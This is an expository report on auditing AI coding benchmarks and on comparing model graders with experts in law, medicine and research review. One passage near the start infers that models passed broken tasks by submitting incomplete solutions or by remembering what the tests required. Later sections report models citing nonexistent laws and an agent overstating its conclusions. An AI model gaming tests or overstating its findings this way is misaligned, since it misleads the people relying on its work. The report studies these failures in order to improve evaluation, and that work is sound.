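The agents could run the tests, explore the project's code and study why earlier attempts had failed. Access to the code helped them distinguish tasks that lacked essential information from those whose missing details an agent could work out from the surrounding files. They examined each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged to be broken.

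Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the task, its tests and the official solution before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken, including at least 49 that the agents and researcher had not judged broken. When the agents had assigned a fault category to a task, the engineers agreed with it 74% of the time.

The largest difference was in tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. One likely reason is that these tests, unlike overly strict ones, produce no failures for an agent to investigate. Finding one requires thinking of a wrong solution that nobody has submitted.

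Weak tests may also help explain the high scores. The best score was 80.3%, but no model could have scored above about 70% if every broken task rejected correct work. Models must have passed some of the broken tasks by submitting incomplete solutions, or by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

Another audit, by the company Datacurve, reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Pro. It found that the tests gave the wrong result on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in finding fault.

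In these audits, neither people nor models were reliable on their own. Three engineers checked each task in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, yet at least 82 of the 500 approved tasks were faulty. Auditors later found these partly by examining tasks that o3 had repeatedly failed. For SWE-bench Pro, the filter reduced the number of reviews needed from 3,655 to 1,430, at five per task, but the engineers then found faults that the agents had missed.

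Nobody knows how many broken tasks the filter missed. The engineers reviewed only the tasks it had flagged, and the agents started from the same list, so the overlap between their findings is no evidence about the other 445 tasks. OpenAI could find out by having engineers review a random sample of those. If they reviewed 60 and found no faults, OpenAI could be reasonably confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken. This would take only 300 more reviews.

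## Professional answers in law, medicine and research: model graders against experts

A program can check code by running it, but someone has to read a legal opinion, medical advice or a research paper to judge it. Model graders now do much of this reading, and several studies have compared their judgments with those of professionals on the same work. In some studies the grader missed almost everything that mattered, while in others it agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

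### The Polish appeal-board exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a given set of facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on both parts. The official examining committee marked the judgments by its usual standards. GPT-4o then marked them using the correct legal analysis and eight criteria taken from the committee's documents.

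| Part of the mark (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: GPT-4o | Claude: committee | Claude: GPT-4o | Bielik: committee | Bielik: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Other substance (30) | 25 | 25 | 15 | 27 | 1 | 24 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

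A candidate needs at least 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The committee failed all three models, while GPT-4o gave each of them far more than 50 points. GPT-4o marked the judgment written by GPT-4.1 51 points higher than the committee did, and 50 of those points came from the legal provisions and the analysis of the facts. GPT-4o put the best and worst papers only five points apart, while the committee put them 29 points apart.

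The committee found that Claude had cited articles of law that don't exist. GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that wasn't in the case and supported its reasoning with irrelevant rulings. Bielik had mostly repeated provisions from the case description, and had given its judgment an earlier date than the appeal it was deciding. Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4o largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses. Some of these are clear misses, since anyone can check the statute to see whether an article exists.

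The judgments looked so professional that the committee also thought they were sound at first, and changed its mind only after reading them closely. GPT-4o may therefore have failed partly because it didn't check them carefully, not only because it lacked legal knowledge.

The multiple-choice test, which needs only an answer key, also hid most of the difference between the models. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%, although the committee thought GPT-4.1's judgment much better. (Claude ran out of time.)

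The study is small, with three exam papers, one committee and one fairly old grader, GPT-4o. The paper doesn't describe the marking as blind, and staff had watched the models take the exam on a livestream, so the examiners may have been harsher because they knew a machine had written the answers. GPT-4o didn't mark any human candidates' papers, so it might have been just as generous to them.

Two of the committee's criticisms also contradict each other. The committee reportedly faulted Claude for naming a panel of one member instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several members when the case required one. Both models decided the same case, so at least one of these criticisms is wrong or misreported. But a few mistakes of this kind could hardly explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

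### Turning legal knowledge into yes-or-no questions

A more detailed rubric can make the grader's job much easier. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), the data company Scale AI had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions about law and finance, each with its own rubric. All contributors to the legal questions had law degrees. A rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Every criterion must test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information needed to score it.

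One criterion, for example, deducts points if the answer discusses section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to that question. The expert who wrote the criterion has already made that judgment, so the grader only has to check whether the answer discusses section 355. In the Polish study, GPT-4o had to judge for itself whether the models had applied the right provisions.

To choose a grader, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models mark answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was:

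| Marker | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |

The two best graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The published figures combine law and finance, so agreement on the legal questions alone could be higher or lower. The experts' kappa of 0.589 is fairly modest for criteria on which most readers were supposed to agree.

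Like rubrics for dangerous answers, these rubrics cover only what their writers thought of. If an answer cites a law that doesn't exist and no criterion covers this, the expert and the model can agree on every criterion without the answer losing any points for the error. An independent expert reviewed the finished rubrics and accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This review tests whether the existing criteria are valid, but it is a weak test of whether any are missing.

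The German benchmark in *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with real university exams. It splits the expert solutions to 115 tax-law questions into separate legal statements, each worth a set number of points. A model grader compares the answer with one statement at a time and can give partial credit. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got only 39% of the points, and most general-purpose open models got less than 25%. Model graders are therefore not always as generous as GPT-4o was in Poland, though low marks aren't necessarily accurate.

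### Testing whether a grader could replace a reviewer

Legal experts often disagree even when they mark the same answer by the same rules. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on Germany's 18-point scale, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

Nagl and colleagues therefore collected several expert marks for each answer. They chose three solutions to each of 15 exam-style cases, one written by a person alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three blind reviewers from a pool of five marked each solution, and so did the author of the case, who knew the intended solution. The model grader, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same ten-part rubric as the reviewers and also had a reference solution.

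Averaged over all 45 solutions, the grader's marks differed from the reviewers' by 0.01 points out of 100. On individual solutions, the grader was typically about 11 points from the reviewers' average, but the three reviewers also differed among themselves, with their highest and lowest marks 24 points apart on average. When the marks were reduced to pass or fail, the grader's kappa with the reviewers was 0.60.

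The study also asked whether the grader could take a reviewer's place. One version of this replacement test treats the case author's mark as the standard. Suppose the author gives a solution 70, a reviewer gives it 60 and the grader gives it 65. The grader is then closer to the standard on that solution. The test makes this comparison on every solution the reviewer marked, then applies a preset margin and a significance test to decide whether the grader did at least as well as that reviewer overall. It repeats this for each reviewer and calculates a winning rate:

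ω = number of reviewers the grader matches or beats / total number of reviewers.

The grader passes if it matches or beats at least half of the reviewers (ω ≥ 0.5). GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions, where it matched or beat three of the five reviewers (ω = 0.60), but failed on model-written solutions, where it didn't match any of them (ω = 0.00).

With five reviewers, the score can change only in steps of 0.20, and losing to one more reviewer would have turned the pass into a fail. The 95% interval for the score of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. A standard interval for a score of zero out of five runs from 0 to 0.52, so the two intervals overlap considerably.

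Each reviewer also marked only 7 to 21 solutions for the test, although its designers recommend 50 to 100. Only 15 solutions were model-written, and each reviewer marked nine of those on average. With so few, even a good grader might fail to win by a statistically significant margin, so part of the drop to zero may reflect a shortage of data.

Some other evidence suggests that model-written answers are harder to grade. The correlation between the grader's marks and the reviewers' was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones, though with only 15 model-written solutions the difference could be chance. Five other graders, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the same drop in the replacement test, but the shortage of data affects those results too.

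A drop in agreement would make sense, because fluent writing can hide a missing step in the argument. The best models in the study tended to write long answers that applied the law poorly to the facts. The graders also disagreed with people more when a solution took a different route from the reference solution.

On the benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini gave the best models marks in the high 60s and people working alone an average of 50. That comparison depends on its marks for model-written answers, where it failed the replacement test. The finding that AI help improves people's answers is better supported, because blind reviewers found an improvement of about 14 points on the smaller set they marked, close to the grader's 15.7.

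### Why the legal results differ

The three studies used different graders, rubrics and answers, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. GPT-4o was the oldest grader, but age alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. GPT-4.1, released only about a year after GPT-4o, matched the experts in the Scale AI study. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the three graders in that study, agreed with the experts least, although it is also a small model.

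Model graders also don't seem to do worse than experts just because a model wrote the answer. Models wrote all the answers in the Scale AI study, and the best graders still did as well as a second expert.

The rubric is the more likely explanation. Scale AI's graders answered narrow questions, while the Polish and German graders had to judge broad qualities such as the analysis of the facts. The review of legal grading in *SoK* also supports this explanation. But a broad rubric worked reasonably well on human-written answers in Germany, so its effect may depend on who wrote the answer.

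Researchers could test this by having GPT-4o and a current model mark the same judgments twice, once with the committee's broad criteria and once with an itemised rubric. Adding some human candidates' papers would show whether the author also matters.

### Medicine

Early evidence from health care suggested that model graders were a poor substitute for professionals. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians and clinical psychologists which of two answers they preferred. A model grader agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so if the preferences were evenly split, these figures correspond to kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.36 and 0.28.

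That study used older models and asked for an overall preference. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses itemised rubrics, with 48,562 criteria written by physicians for 5,000 health conversations. Scale AI later based its scoring for law and finance on the same method. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians at judging whether answers met some of the HealthBench criteria, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician on five of the seven themes.

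Like the legal result, this shows only that a model can apply experts' criteria about as consistently as an expert can.

Studies of newer graders don't always compare them with clinicians. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to choose a grader for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. Five models marked the coach's feedback on seven measures. On six of them, two graders that can run on a college's own hardware agreed with the commercial graders about as closely as the commercial graders agreed with each other, with no statistically detectable difference.

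No dental hygienist marked the feedback, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training examples and reference answers, which no expert checked. The graders could therefore all be wrong in the same way. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a way to choose graders for experts to test. They also cite an earlier study in which two small graders gave very repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

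One commercial grader reported made-up content in some of the feedback, but none of the other four graders did. Its reports may have been false alarms, or it may have been the only grader to notice real errors. A majority vote would have dismissed the reports either way. Only someone who knows dental hygiene could say whether that was right, and the study had no such expert.

### AI-written papers judged by the people who asked the question

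In research, there may be no correct answer to compare a paper against, and conference reviewers are an uncertain standard too. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had worked on the same question for months, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

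One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, and the authors were impressed by their literature reviews. But the experiments relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and the conclusions didn't follow from the results. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals inside the model that might reveal a change in the data. When they failed, it concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The authors also found both papers very hard to read.

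An automated reviewer had read the same papers. It was a separate agent that saw only the finished document and a NeurIPS review form. It found many of the same faults:

| Paper | Original author's criticism | Automated reviewer's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits tested appear hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | One measure is weak and possibly circular | A fixed word list may be measuring topic, not verbosity |
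| Data changes | A few failed signals can't prove that none exist | Six hand-designed statistics can't rule out an advantage |
| Data changes | The work repeats one named earlier paper and part of another | The result largely confirms an existing belief |

The authors were therefore better than the automated reviewer at judging which faults mattered, though they found few that it had missed entirely. The automated reviewer listed the most serious problems among many minor ones and usually called the papers "weak rejects". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a different approach. In the last row of the table, the author's criticism was also more specific, because he could name the earlier work that the agent had repeated.

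Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how accurate the automated reviewer was. It never recommended accepting a paper, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. An obvious next step would be to have it review the original authors' papers as well. Another review tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

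The human verdicts have their own weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI agent had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach to the question, and were coauthors of the study. Some of the study team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Still, the main criticisms are fairly easy to check from the papers, and the automated reviewer made many of them too. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the resulting paper had similar problems, though the original author didn't score it.

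### Research reports on which experts disagreed

Model graders did much better in another 2026 study, *The Alien Space of Science*, by Artiles, Weiss and colleagues. They built a system that proposes research ideas and had an automated pipeline turn some of them into experiments and written reports. They used GPT-5.5 to compare the reports. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair, and five people judged each of ten pairs.

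GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

It may seem odd that a model could agree with experts more than they agree with each other, but this is what a good grader should do if the experts are inconsistent. Suppose one report in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

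p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58, which gives p = 0.7.

A grader that always picked the better report would agree with each expert only 70% of the time, because the experts would be wrong the other 30%. On these assumptions, a grader with 68% agreement would pick the better report about 95% of the time.

The real figure is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. At the bottom of that range, the same calculation has the grader picking the better report only 60% of the time. The calculation also counts a report as better if experts tend to prefer it. If polished writing impressed both the experts and GPT-5.5, their agreement would raise the figure even if the polished report was not better.

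This result is consistent with the one from the two rejected papers, because GPT-5.5 only had to choose the better of two AI-written reports, and both could have been unpublishable. The experts also differed, since the online recruits knew the general field and read one pair of reports, while the original authors knew the exact question and the earlier work on it. Some of the recruits' disagreement may have come from gaps in their knowledge that specialists wouldn't have.

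### What counts as a missed failure when experts disagree

A model grader that overlooks a made-up article of law has missed a real fault, but scores are harder to judge. If two reviewers give the same legal answer 60 and 36, a model grader's score of 48 doesn't clearly show that it missed anything.

Comparing the grader with the average expert, though reasonable, can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose two reviewers miss that an answer relies on a repealed law and give it 60, while a third notices and gives it 30. The average is 50. A grader that also missed the problem and gave the answer 60 would be only 10 points from the average, well within the usual range of disagreement. The only reviewer who caught the problem would be 20 points from the average and would look the least reliable.

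METR's correction for inconsistent software maintainers can't solve this problem either, because it adjusts the overall acceptance rate without settling who was right about a particular patch. Someone would have to go back to the answers on which experts differed and ask why. If one reviewer found an error of law and the others agree it is an error once they see it, the others missed a failure, and so did any grader that passed the answer. If the reviewers still disagree after discussing it, the difference is probably one of judgement, and it makes little sense to say that the grader missed a failure.

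The headline agreement figures in these studies don't distinguish a grader that shares experts' taste but misses serious errors from one that catches every serious error and differs from experts only on matters of taste. Either could have a kappa of 0.60.

### Who supplied the expertise

In the Scale AI study, the 182 professionals wrote roughly six questions each, with about 18 criteria per question. The company then tested 20 models three times on the full set, which required about 1.16 million yes-or-no decisions (19,356 criteria × 60 runs), more than any group of lawyers and financial professionals could reasonably have made. The model grader did nearly all the marking, but it applied criteria that the experts had written.

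Saying that such a grader "matches experts" can therefore be misleading, because it matches them only at checking an answer against a list that other experts wrote. A developer who used the same grader without the list shouldn't expect the same result. The Polish study suggests what might go wrong, because GPT-4o had to judge for itself how well the models had applied the law, even though it had the official criteria and the correct analysis.

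Itemised rubrics also work best when experts can say in advance what a good answer contains, as a tax lawyer usually can. The researchers who wrote the two NeurIPS submissions could have listed their own methods and findings, but an agent that answered the question in a different and better way would have scored badly on that list. Instead, they used a general review form and their knowledge of the subject to judge whether the agent had found anything worth publishing.
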